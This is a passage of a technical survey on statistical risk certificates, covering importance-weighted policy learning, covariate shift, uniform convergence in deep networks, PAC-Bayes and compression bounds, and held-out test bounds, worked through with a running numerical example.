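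The self-normalized estimate is harder to certify because it is a ratio, so it is slightly biased and isn't a sum of independent terms. The usual proofs therefore don't apply directly, and *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* leaves it out of its analysis for this reason. The paper does cover another alternative, the doubly robust estimator, which starts from a predicted loss for each decision and uses the weights only to correct the prediction's errors. If the prediction comes from separate data, the corrected terms are independent and their average is unbiased, even if the prediction is poor. With losses between −1 and 0, predicting a 4% failure rate for every patient reduces the variance from 18.3 to 0.77. Predictions that distinguish between patients can reduce it further.

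### Counterfactual risk minimization

The accuracy of risk estimates can vary greatly between policies. A policy that resembles the logging policy has weights near 1, and its estimate is almost as accurate as if the policy had collected the data itself. A policy that prefers rarely logged actions has a few large weights, which make its estimate noisy. A learner that picks the policy with the lowest estimated risk will tend to choose one with a noisy estimate, which is another instance of the winner's curse.

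Swaminathan and Joachims address this by applying Maurer and Pontil's uniform bound to weighted losses. They clip the weights at M, divide the weighted losses by M and add 1, which puts them between 0 and 1 as the bound requires. Converting back gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every policy in the class,

R(π) ≤ R̂_M(π) + √( 18V̂(π)Q / n ) + 15MQ / (n − 1),

where R̂_M is the estimated risk with clipped weights, V̂ is the sample variance of the weighted losses, and Q is the logarithm of 10/δ times a covering number. The losses here lie between −1 and 0.

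The range term is now M times as large as in the unweighted bound. In the running case, with M = 20 and a class that has as many loss patterns as one of VC dimension 10, the range term is 2.7 and the variance term is 1.7. The bound is so large that it is vacuous, and certifying a measured loss of 4% would take about 680 million cases.

The bound is more useful as a guide to training. Counterfactual risk minimization chooses the policy that minimizes

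R̂_M(π) + λ √( V̂(π)/n ),

which is sample variance penalization applied to weighted losses. Their algorithm, POEM, learns policies that choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear score. Ordinary stochastic gradient methods need an objective that is a sum over cases, but the square root of the variance mixes all the cases together. POEM therefore replaces it with an upper bound that is such a sum, and updates the bound after each pass through the data.

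The experiments used four datasets in which each example has several correct labels. A classifier trained on 5% of the examples served as the logging policy. It sampled labels for every training example four times, and the learner's only feedback was the number of wrong labels in each sample. The table shows the average number of wrong labels per test example over ten runs.

| Policy | Scene | Yeast | TMC | LYRL |
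|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 1.54 | 5.55 | 3.45 | 1.46 |
| Trained without the variance penalty | 1.19 | 4.64 | 2.81 | 0.92 |
| Trained with the variance penalty | 1.17 | 4.48 | 2.20 | 0.92 |
| Classifier trained on the correct labels | 0.66 | 2.82 | 1.19 | 0.22 |

The penalty significantly lowered the error on every dataset, by between 0.3% (LYRL) and 22% (TMC). Most of the gain over the logging policy came from importance weighting itself. Swaminathan and Joachims chose λ by its performance on a held-out quarter of the log, so these results support the penalty as a training method but don't test the bound. A developer who needs a certificate can evaluate the trained policy on another part of the log, as Seldonian algorithms do, and the resulting bound needs slack for only one policy.

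### Dividing each error by its own uncertainty

The estimate can be far off for a policy that takes actions the logging policy was very unlikely to take. A uniform bound that gives every policy the same slack must cover this worst case. Theories of policy learning have therefore usually assumed that the logging policy takes every action with at least some minimum probability. This assumption can fail when some treatments are expensive or when the logging policy was itself learning to avoid bad ones.

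Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, remove this assumption by giving each policy its own slack. They consider policies that take one definite action in each case. Let eᵢ be the logging probability of the action that policy π would take in case i. Their measure of uncertainty, V(π), is the largest of three quantities:

- (1/n) √( Σ 1/eᵢ² ), summed over the cases where the logged action matches π's
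- (1/n) √( Σ 1/eᵢ ), summed over all cases
- (1/n) ( Σ 1/eᵢ³ )^(1/4), also summed over all cases

The first reflects the weights observed in the sample, and the second reflects their expected size. The third allows for chance variation in the first. In the running example, the first two are 0.045 and the third is 0.009.

Their theorem bounds the supremum of the ratio between each policy's estimation error and its V(π). With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies |R̂(π) − R(π)| ≤ βV(π), where

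β = 10 √( 2( d ln(nK²) + ln(16/δ) ) ),

K is the number of actions and d is the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two actions.

The ratio is easier to control than the error because a large weight raises both its numerator and its denominator. Symmetrization turns the error into a sum of terms with random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, such a sum divided by the square root of the sum of its squared terms exceeds t with probability at most e^(−t²/2), however large the individual terms are. This is why the theorem needs no upper limit on the weights, and why Jin and colleagues describe it as a generalization of the empirical Bernstein inequality.

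The learner then picks the policy with the lowest R̂(π) + βV(π), an approach known as pessimism. By the same argument as for sample variance penalization, the chosen policy's risk is at most R(π*) + 2βV(π*), where π* is the best policy in the class, so only the best policy needs good coverage in the log. Suppose the logging policy gave one treatment to 1% of patients, but the best policy uses only treatments that each patient had at least a 25% chance of receiving. Earlier guarantees contain a factor of 1/√0.01 = 10, while the new one contains 1/√0.25 = 2. If the best policy is itself poorly covered, the bound still holds with any well-covered, nearly best policy in place of π*.

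Jin and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can improve on this dependence on the best policy's coverage. Clipping doesn't give the same guarantee, because its bias can favour the wrong policy. Jin and colleagues also found that pessimism improved the learned policies in simulations and on 33 real-world datasets.

The inequality for all policies could serve as a certificate, but its constants are too large. With d = 10 and 20 actions, β is 178 and the slack in the running case is 7.9. Certifying a 4% loss would take about 12 billion cases. Also, V(π) depends only on the logging probabilities, so the bound is no tighter for low-risk policies, even though their estimates have low variance. In the running case, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.009, a fifth of V(π).

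### Other ways to measure harm

A policy with a low average loss can still occasionally produce very large losses. In *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2026) extend the pessimistic approach to risk measures such as conditional value at risk, the average outcome over a chosen share of the worst cases. They use the weighted log to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under a policy, with an error bound that holds at every point of the distribution. The error in the risk measure is then at most that bound multiplied by a constant L, which limits how quickly the measure changes with the distribution.

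This covers many measures at once, and the excess risk shrinks at the same rate as for the average. But a certificate also depends on the constant L. With losses between 0 and 1, L is 1 for the average but 20 for the average over the worst 5% of cases, so an error of 0.01 in the distribution can change the second measure by 0.2. In the running example, all the failures fall within the worst 5% of cases, so a risk of 4% becomes an average of 80% over those cases.

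The method of Jin and colleagues rejects any policy that, in even one logged case, would take an action that the logging policy had no chance of taking. The method of Wan and colleagues can instead count such a case as having the worst possible outcome, so ten such cases in 10,000 raise the estimated average loss by at most 0.1 percentage points.

A policy can also improve the average outcome while harming some people. If a treatment helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount, treating everyone improves the average. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) instead limits the probability that the policy treats a new person who would have done better without treatment. The paper treats outcomes as either good or bad, so harm means a bad outcome with treatment and a good one without it.

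Treatment harms a person who would have a bad outcome with it and a good outcome without it, but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. If 10% of a group would have a bad outcome with treatment and 30% would have a good outcome without it, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. Each arm of a randomized experiment reveals one of the two conditions, which can serve as a cautious substitute for harm. The method compares each new person's score with the scores of suitable participants in the experiment to get a p-value for the hypothesis that treatment would harm the person. The policy treats the person only if the p-value is at most α.

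In a randomized experiment, this method limits the probability of harm to α at any sample size, without assumptions about how outcomes depend on personal characteristics. It also needs no extra margin for the complexity of a policy class. However, the guarantee is an average over experiments and new people. With observational data, where the treatment probabilities are unknown, it holds only asymptotically. Jin and Egami applied the method to an AI-powered intervention against conspiracy beliefs, where it controlled the harm rate.

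### When the population changes

Covariate shift is a change in a population's mix of cases that leaves the outcomes for each kind of case the same. Suppose a type of transaction makes up 1% of a bank's old data but will be 10% of its future business. To match the future mix, each old transaction of this type should have a weight of 10, and every other transaction a weight of about 0.91.

One way to apply these weights is rejection sampling, which keeps each old case with probability proportional to its weight. The remaining cases form an ordinary sample from the new population, so all the earlier bounds apply. But with a largest weight of 10, only about 1,000 of 10,000 cases remain. For a fixed rule that errs on 4% of both types, the Bernstein-type slack is 0.016, and the rule fails. Weighting the losses directly uses all 10,000 cases. The average squared weight is 1.8, so the slack is 0.0075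 and the rule passes.

Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, add direct weighting to the Learn then Test method of Angelopoulos and colleagues. They tested it on a synthetic fraud-detection task with a limit on false alarms and on an image-classification task with a limit on how often a set of predicted labels omits the right one. It consistently used more of the permitted risk than rejection sampling did, so it missed fewer frauds and produced smaller label sets. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds Under Covariate Shift* gives such label sets high-probability guarantees that depend on how severe the shift is.

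These methods require the weights, which users often have to estimate from unlabelled cases in each population. Errors in those estimates cause errors in the certificate. If nobody knows how the population will change, a learner can use distributionally robust optimization. Mandal (2026) applies it to policy learning in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*. It did better than ordinary policy learning in experiments based on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, with different counties for training and testing, but the theory bounds only the policy's regret.

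### Policies that collect their own data

When a policy keeps learning while in use, its early outcomes influence its later actions, and therefore which cases appear in the log. The logged losses are then not independent, although most of the proofs above require them to be. Jin and colleagues extend their theorem to such logs, provided the system records its action probabilities at each step. Their guarantee allows the probabilities of bad actions to fall to zero at any speed, as long as the best policy's actions remain likely enough.

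A developer may also need to control the risk of each new version before deploying it. Prinster and colleagues start with a safe policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, and deploy a policy whose action probabilities are proportional to min(π(a|x), βπ₀(a|x)). Suppose there are two treatments, and the safe policy gives the aggressive one with probability 2% and the optimized policy with probability 60%. With β = 5, the aggressive treatment is capped at 10% and the other stays at 40%, so rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives 20% and 80%.

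Limiting how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the safe policy's also limits the weights, which makes the safe policy's data more informative. In the running case, Bennett's inequality would certify a new policy with a measured loss of 4% if the policy were fixed before the log was collected and its weights were at most 3. However, the developer uses the log to choose β, so the new policy is not fixed in advance.

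The method raises β in steps from a very small value. At each step it estimates the mixture's risk from the weighted log, adding a hypothetical case with the worst possible loss. It stops at the last value before the estimate exceeds α. It searches upwards because the risk may rise, fall and rise again as β grows, and a later value may look safe by chance.

Prinster and colleagues prove that with losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε, where ε is an upper bound on the average relative change in the chosen β when one case in the data is replaced by another. If the limit α is 5% and ε is 1%, the bound on expected loss is 5.95%. Like that of conformal risk control, this guarantee holds on average.

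The theorem also assumes weights that account exactly for how each past policy depended on earlier data. Computing them requires summing over all orderings of the log, which is feasible only for tiny logs. In practice, the method treats all past policies as a single mixture, and the theorem doesn't cover this approximation.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated biomolecular design task where some sequences are infeasible. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the infeasibility rate near the chosen limit. With limits above 60%, the controlled model also found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

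Guo and colleagues seek a guarantee that holds with high probability rather than on average. They use a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap to estimate the margin needed to cover the largest underestimate of risk among the candidate policies. For each candidate, they take the difference between each logged case's loss and the estimated risk, and multiply it by the case's weight. They then multiply each case's result by a random number from a standard normal distribution, add up the results for each candidate, and record the largest total. They repeat this many times with fresh random numbers to approximate the distribution of the largest underestimate, and use its 1 − δ quantile as the margin.

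Each repetition uses the same random numbers for all candidates, so candidates with similar errors get similar totals. A thousand identical policies would need a margin of 1.6 standard errors, the same as a single policy, while a thousand policies with independent errors and equal variance would need 3.9.

With one candidate and 500 matching patients, the method gives an upper bound of 5.7% in the running case, so the policy fails. The exact binomial bound for 20 failures in 500 is 5.8%. The two differ because the normal approximation ignores the skew of rare failures. As a result, a policy with a risk of exactly 5% would pass on about 5.6% of samples instead of the intended 5%. These discrepancies disappear as the number of rounds grows. The theorem also assumes a fixed, finite set of candidates and requires every action's probability to stay above some positive minimum.

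Guo and colleagues also propose a faster approximation of the exact weights. They make a table of the probability that each past policy, and the new one, would have given to each logged action. They then rescale the rows and columns repeatedly until each sums to 1, and use the new policy's row as the weights. Under certain conditions, their upper limit on the estimate's variance is no larger than the one for ordinary importance weighting. The gain is mainly in small samples. With two actions and a minimum probability of 5%, the largest share of the total weight that one case can have falls from 38% to 28% at 50 cases, but hardly changes at 10,000.

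The first two tests of the method were breast cancer diagnosis, with a 4% limit on missed cancers, and choosing investments, with a 10% limit on picking the worst one. Across 500 simulated runs of each task, the method had the lowest risk of those compared and stayed within the limit about as often as intended. A third test used a language model that could decline to answer safety questions, with a 10% limit on errors among its answers. The method also met its target there, but the sequence of models was fixed in advance, so this test didn't involve policies that influence their own data.

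A further experiment tested this method and Learn then Test on removing false claims from a language model's answers to medical questions, without any policy updates. Both kept the share of false claims within the limit as often as required. Learn then Test discarded many more true claims, because its concentration inequalities are valid at every sample size and so need a wider margin.

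## Large neural networks and the case against uniform bounds (2017 onwards)

Developers often want certificates for neural networks that have more parameters than training cases. The VC dimension of such a network is usually at least its number of parameters, so the VC bounds above are vacuous. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) note that these bounds are already vacuous with 72 units in the first layer on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Yet much larger networks make few errors on new digits.

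### Networks that fit random labels

One possible explanation is that a network's training algorithm reaches only a simple part of its function class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A network with 1.6 million parameters classified all the training images and 86% of the test images correctly. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The network matched every random training label but classified only 9.8% of test images correctly, about as good as guessing. On ImageNet, another network matched 95% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

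This experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly. If a class can fit any labels, the complexity term M is close to 1 and the bound on the risk exceeds 100%. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters can fit any labels on n cases with k inputs each, so 20,100 parameters are enough for 10,000 cases with 100 inputs.

Regularization does not explain the low test error either. Cropping images at random and penalizing large weights raised test accuracy only from 86% to 89%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment with random labels shows that the algorithm is not limited to a simple set of rules. With random labels, the true risk has to be high. If the algorithm could reach only a simple set of rules, the gap between true and measured risk would be small, so the training error would also have been high,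 but it was almost zero.

The experiment leaves open whether the algorithm reaches a much smaller set of rules when the labels are real. A bound may use such a set if the set depends only on the distribution, not on the sample. Many later papers therefore bounded the error over networks whose weights stay small or close to their starting values.

### A uniform bound over only the learned rules

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that uniform convergence bounds can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes, updating the weights after every image. The test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the weights moved further from their starting values as n grew, and the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, quadrupling the sample would cut the error by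 about 45% and multiply the bounds by about 2.6 or more. The problem was less severe when each update used more images.

They then asked whether any choice of class could help. In their definition of a uniform bound, the user first discards a set of possible samples with total probability at most δ. The class contains only the rules that the algorithm learns from the remaining samples. No smaller class would still contain the learned rule with probability 1 − δ. The bound is the largest absolute gap between the true risk of any rule in the class and its empirical risk on any of the remaining samples.

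Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates that reveal the label and D noise coordinates drawn from a normal distribution with variance 32/D. The algorithm adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, and uses the total as its weights. The score of a case, counted as positive when it favours the right label, then has two parts:

- The signal contributes 4 to every case, old or new.
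- The noise contributes about 32 to a training case, because that case's own noise is part of the weights. For a new case, it contributes a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(n/D).

With 10,000 training cases and 10 million noise coordinates, this standard deviation is about 1. The rule makes no errors on the training cases and about 4 errors per 100,000 new cases.

Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the sample gives a mirrored sample, on which each case scores about 4 − 32 = −28, so the rule gets every case wrong. The mirrored sample is exactly as probable as the original, so the user can't discard all such samples. If δ is at most 1/4, both members of a mirrored pair are kept with probability at least one half. The class then contains a rule with a true risk near 0 and an empirical risk of 1 on a kept sample, so the bound is close to 1 even though every rule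 in the class is excellent.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The task was to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, even with about 60,000 training points, while its error on random test points kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that large networks generally learn a simple boundary with many tiny distortions around the training points.

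The failure in these examples is harmless for a certificate, because the empirical risk is far above the true risk. A certificate needs only the one-sided supremum G, which can't exceed the largest true risk in the class, and that risk is tiny here. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, but say that existing techniques in effect produce two-sided bounds.

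The Rademacher complexity bound becomes loose here at the symmetrization step, which replaces E[G] with M. For any pattern of random signs, if the noise is reversed in the cases with a positive sign, the algorithm would learn from the altered sample a rule that errs on exactly those cases in the original sample. M is therefore close to 1, while E[G] is close to 0.

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a rule with few parameters, low risk and a useful bound. Nagarajan and Kolter object that this would not fully explain why the original rule works, but someone who only needs a certificate could use the simplified rule instead.

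### Replies that keep uniform convergence

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) bounds the risk of a learned rule by comparing it with a surrogate, a similar rule that depends less on the sample. The learned rule's gap between true and empirical risk is the sum of three parts: the surrogate's gap, the difference between the two rules' true risks, and the difference between their empirical risks. Uniform convergence has to bound only the surrogate's gap.

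They illustrate this with inputs made of zeros and ones. The learned rule errs only on the opposite of a training input, with every zero and one swapped, so its risk is tiny. But it misclassifies every input in a sample of these opposites, and the two-sided uniform bound fails as before. Their surrogate redraws the first k digits of each training input at random. This leaves the expected true risk unchanged and hardly raises the empirical risk, but it removes most of the errors on the opposites.

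For 10,000 cases with 100 digits each, forgetting 20 digits gives a bound of 0.14 on the expected gap, forgetting 25 gives 0.004, and forgetting 30 gives 0.0001. These figures bound the average gap over samples. Because the learned rule makes no errors on its sample, multiplying them by 20 gives a certificate with 95% confidence, by Markov's inequality. The bound for 25 digits then becomes about 0.09, which is above the 5% limit, while the bound for 30 digits stays well below it.

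A surrogate may be impossible to construct in practice. For linear regression with more inputs than cases, Negrea and colleagues use as the surrogate the rule that the algorithm would have learned from noiseless labels. This surrogate explains the low risk, but users cannot compute a certificate from it because they do not have those labels.

Lijia Zhou and colleagues suggested a different repair in 2020, which was to take the supremum only over rules that fit the actual sample perfectly. This excludes the harmful combination in Nagarajan and Kolter's example, because a rule that fails on the mirrored sample no longer counts when that sample is the one observed. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove such a bound for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. With high probability, every perfectly fitting rule whose weight vector has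 length at most B has a squared-error risk of at most

(1 + γ) B²T / n,

where T is the expected squared length of an input and γ shrinks as n grows. The leading constant of 1 lets them prove that the smallest perfectly fitting rule approaches the best possible risk under suitable conditions, even though it fits noisy labels exactly.

The result can't certify the rule in the running example, which makes 400 errors on its sample. The constants are also large. If the constant in the general theorem is 66, its maximum, the theorem requires more than 13,000 cases at 95% confidence.

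### PAC-Bayes bounds

The main alternative is a PAC-Bayes bound, which avoids the supremum. It applies to a randomized rule, which draws a fresh rule from a distribution Q for each decision. Before seeing the sample, the user fixes another distribution over rules, the prior P. The learner may then use the whole sample to choose Q, called the posterior. Despite the names, Q need not follow from P by Bayes' theorem, and the guarantee holds even if the prior is a poor guess.

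The penalty for choosing Q is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, KL(Q‖P), which is the average under Q of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's density to P's. If Q is the prior restricted to a set of rules with prior probability a, the divergence is ln(1/a). For the best tenth of the prior, the divergence is therefore about 2.3.

The standard bound, due to John Langford and Matthias Seeger and slightly improved by Andreas Maurer, uses the same divergence between two error rates,

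kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

As García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, state it, for n ≥ 8 and losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n,

where R(Q) and R̂(Q) are the true and empirical risks averaged over Q. The upper bound on the risk is the largest value of R(Q) that satisfies the inequality, which a computer can find numerically.

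The proof starts with one fixed rule, for which the expected value of e^(n·kl(R̂‖R)) is at most 2√n. The prior P does not depend on the sample, so the average of this exponential over P also has an expected value of at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. For any distribution Q, the average of a quantity under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under P. Since this holds for every Q at once, the learner can choose Q freely.

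In the running case, kl(0.04‖0.05) × 10,000 is 11.3. The logarithm accounts for 8.3 of this, so a randomized rule with a measured loss of 4% passes only if its divergence is at most 3.0. This lets the learner narrow the prior to a region holding as little as about a twentieth of its mass. If the learner doesn't narrow the prior at all, the upper bound on expected loss is 4.85%.

This makes PAC-Bayes a poor way to choose one rule from a list. With equal prior probabilities, picking one of N rules adds a penalty of ln N, so the list could have at most 19 rules. A union bound based on the same divergence between error rates allows about 3,900. The PAC-Bayes limit is smaller by a factor of 2√n = 200 because the bound must hold for every possible posterior. PAC-Bayes does better when many rules are nearly alike, because the posterior can spread over all of them with little penalty.

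### When the variance form is tighter

Tolstikhin and Seldin, in *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality*, use the sample variance instead. The user fixes two constants c₁ and c₂ above 1, and the bound is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + (1 + c₁) √( (e − 2) V̄ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2ν₁/δ) ) / n ),

where ν₁ grows very slowly with n. V̄ is an upper bound on the average variance of the rules under Q, capped at 1/4. Writing A for KL(Q‖P) + ln(2ν₂/δ), where ν₂ is similar to ν₁, and V̂ for the average sample variance, it equals

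V̄ = V̂ + (1 + c₂) √( V̂A / (2(n − 1)) ) + 2c₂A/(n − 1).

If the divergence is too large relative to nV̄, a slack of 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2ν₁/δ))/n replaces the square root. The proof applies the PAC-Bayes argument twice, once to the variance and once to the risk. The variance step uses the same self-bounding property as Maurer and Pontil's inequality.

This variance form can be much tighter when the average sample variance is below about 0.7 times the measured loss. It has no advantage for 0/1 losses with a low risk, because the variance is then nearly as large as the risk. The table uses 10,000 cases, a measured loss of 4%, a divergence of 3, and Tolstikhin and Seldin's choice of 1.15 for both constants.

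| Loss | Slack, kl form | Slack, variance form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0128 |
| Graded, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0031 |

If the graded loss were that of the tumour-outlining rule described earlier, the rule would still meet the 5% limit under the variance form at a divergence of about 27. In Tolstikhin and Seldin's simulated regression problems, the variance form gave the tighter bound in samples of more than about 1,000 cases. In smaller samples, its terms of order 1/n dominate.

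### Certificates for trained networks

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training cases. They trained networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. After ordinary training, they added independent normal noise to each weight and adjusted both the weights and the amount of noise to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound. More noise brings the posterior closer to the prior, but too much causes errors. The method therefore searches for a broad region of weights where nearly every network does well.

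Dziugaite and Roy (2017) centred the prior on the network's random initial weights, which do not depend on the data. They chose the prior's width from a fixed grid and used a union bound to account for the choice. To estimate the randomized network's empirical risk, they sampled 150,000 networks from the posterior and allowed for the error in that estimate. The bounds hold with probability 96.5%.

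| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, ordinary network | Test error, randomized network | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

Increasing the number of parameters fivefold raised the bound by only about six percentage points. But the bounds could not certify any of these networks against a 5% limit. Bounds computed from held-out images were about 3%. The smallest divergence in these experiments was 5,144. If it stayed the same as the sample grew, certifying the first network would take about 860,000 images. With 10,000 cases and a measured loss of 4%, that divergence would give a bound of 49%.

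In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) brought the bound much closer to the test error on MNIST and obtained non-vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10, partly by using a better training objective. Dziugaite and Roy had simplified the kl bound to R̂(Q) + √(K/2), where K is the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes inequality. This is loose for small risks. With a divergence of 3 in the running case, the simplified bound gives a slack of 0.024, compared with 0.0107 for the quadratic version that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used and 0.0100 for the exact kl form. García-Pérez and colleagues have since found a closed formula that gives 0.0105.

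The other improvement was to train the prior on part of the data. The certificate then uses only the remaining cases, and the divergence measures how far the posterior moves from a network that already works. Splitting the data this way can remove the advantage of using all of it. García-Pérez and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10 the posterior hardly moved from the trained prior and was no more accurate. In such cases, the method amounts to training on one part of the data and testing on the other.

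### From a randomized network to the one in use

A PAC-Bayes certificate guarantees that decisions meet a risk constraint if the developer draws new weights from the posterior for each case. The guarantee covers the average risk over the posterior, so it may not hold for a single network that is drawn once and kept. If 95% of the posterior's networks never erred and the other 5% always did, the average risk would be 5%, but a developer who kept one network would have a 5% chance of getting one that always errs.

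For decisions between two options, the developer can instead take a majority vote over the posterior. When the vote is wrong, networks with at least half of the posterior probability are wrong, so the vote's risk is at most twice the certified average. Dziugaite and Roy's best bound would rise from 16.1% to 32.2%. A vote over thousands of networks also takes a lot of computation.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, certify the single network at the posterior's mean weights. One can measure on the sample how much that network's loss differs from the randomized network's average loss, but the difference may be larger on new cases. Their guarantee allows for this possible increase, which they bound by the Rademacher complexity of the class of such differences. This complexity is small when the loss changes smoothly near the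 mean weights.

Earlier methods for single networks relied on margins and could leave an error that more data did not remove. The new penalty shrinks to zero as the sample grows. But the loss must be smooth, so a developer with a 0/1 loss has to use a smooth upper bound on it. The general theorem also contains an unspecified constant.

Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, give a certificate for randomized controllers, such as those that steer a machine under random disturbances. It allows unbounded losses if their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the slack is at most

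√( 2S ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ) / (n − 1) ),

where S is the average over Q of a variance-like limit on each controller's loss. They also add Lρ to the risk, where ρ limits how far the disturbances in use may differ from those in training, and L is how fast the loss can change with the disturbance, averaged over Q. If L is 2 and the typical shift is at most 0.01, this adds 0.02.

For losses known only to lie between 0 and 1, S is 1/4. In the running case, the slack is then 0.025 even with no divergence and no shift, so the controller fails. The certificate limits the average loss, so a developer who wants to limit how often the machine leaves a safe region would need a loss that counts those events. But the method assumes the loss changes gradually with the disturbance, and a 0/1 count jumps from one value to the other.

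### Language models and compression

For very large models, researchers have mostly compressed the model itself. The user fixes a coding scheme in advance and gives each rule a share of δ that halves with every extra bit in its description. In the resulting union bound, each bit adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the ln(1/δ) term. In the running case, a rule with a measured loss of 4% could have a description of at most 11 bits. A model with a billion parameters stored at 4 bits each would need about 2.5 trillion independent cases.

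Language models train on trillions of tokens, which are words and word fragments. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) reports that in 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2 by combining compression with fine-tuning and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Than and Phan object that these bounds apply to modified models and may be uninformative about the originals. That objection matters less if a developer is willing to deploy the compressed model.

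Tokens in a text are not independent, so a bound that counts each token as a case cannot use an inequality that assumes independence. Freedman's inequality extends Bernstein's to martingales, which here allows each token's loss to be compared with its expected value given the preceding text. In 2025, Marc Finzi and colleagues proved a version that uses only measured quantities and applied it to models trained with the most efficient balance of size and data. They found that larger models should have a smaller gap between training and expected loss.

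The number of parameters per token stays constant under this balance, so the improvement has to come from elsewhere. With 20 tokens per parameter and 4 bits per parameter, the description length is 0.14 nats per token for a model of any size. The variance term is about √(0.28V), where V is the variance of the loss, so halving V from 1 to 0.5 reduces the term from 0.53 to 0.37. Finzi and colleagues found that larger models have lower loss variance and lose less accuracy when compressed to a given number of bits.

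For 0/1 losses, the same description length prevents certification at any scale. Even with independent cases, a measured loss of 4% and a description length of 0.14 per case would give an upper bound of about 23%. A larger sample would not help if the model grew in proportion.

The loss in these language-model bounds is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If the model's most probable token is wrong, the correct one had a probability of at most one half, so the loss was at least ln 2. The share of wrong predictions is therefore at most the average loss divided by ln 2. Guaranteeing an error rate of 5% this way would require an average loss below 0.035, while large models typically have losses of around 2.

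A martingale bound is also conditional on the preceding text, so it limits the expected loss for the contexts in the training data, not for new documents. To constrain the risk of wrong medical answers or approved frauds, a developer would need to define a loss on those decisions and measure it on a sample of cases.

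## Testing candidate rules on held-out data (2019 onwards)

A developer can avoid bounding the error of a whole function class by setting part of the sample aside and training on the rest to produce one candidate rule or a short list. The held-out data did not influence the candidates, so the inequality for a single fixed rule applies to each of them, even if they are neural networks with billions of parameters. Researchers call the result a test-set bound.

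Suppose the developer in the running case trains on 5,000 cases and holds out the other 5,000, on which the candidate makes 200 errors (4%). By the exact binomial bound, its risk is at most 4.49% with 95% confidence, so it passes, as it would with 224 errors.

If training produced 1,000 candidates and the developer wants to keep the best, each test can use only a thousandth of δ. Statisticians call this form of the union bound the Bonferroni correction. The correction raises the upper bound for 200 errors to 0.0519, so the best candidate narrowly fails. That candidate would pass with at most 191 errors, or with 200 errors if there were no more than about 108 candidates.

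Without splitting the sample, the developer could have tested roughly 40,000 rules on all 10,000 cases instead of 108 on half of them, but would have had to write them down before seeing any data. The 108 rules can come from any search over the first half.

Holding out fewer cases leaves more for training but makes a good rule more likely to fail the test. A measured loss of 4% on about 1,350 held-out cases would be enough to certify a rule. However, a rule with a true risk of 4% would pass a test of that size only about 54% of the time, compared with 96% for a test on 5,000 cases.

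### Seldonian algorithms

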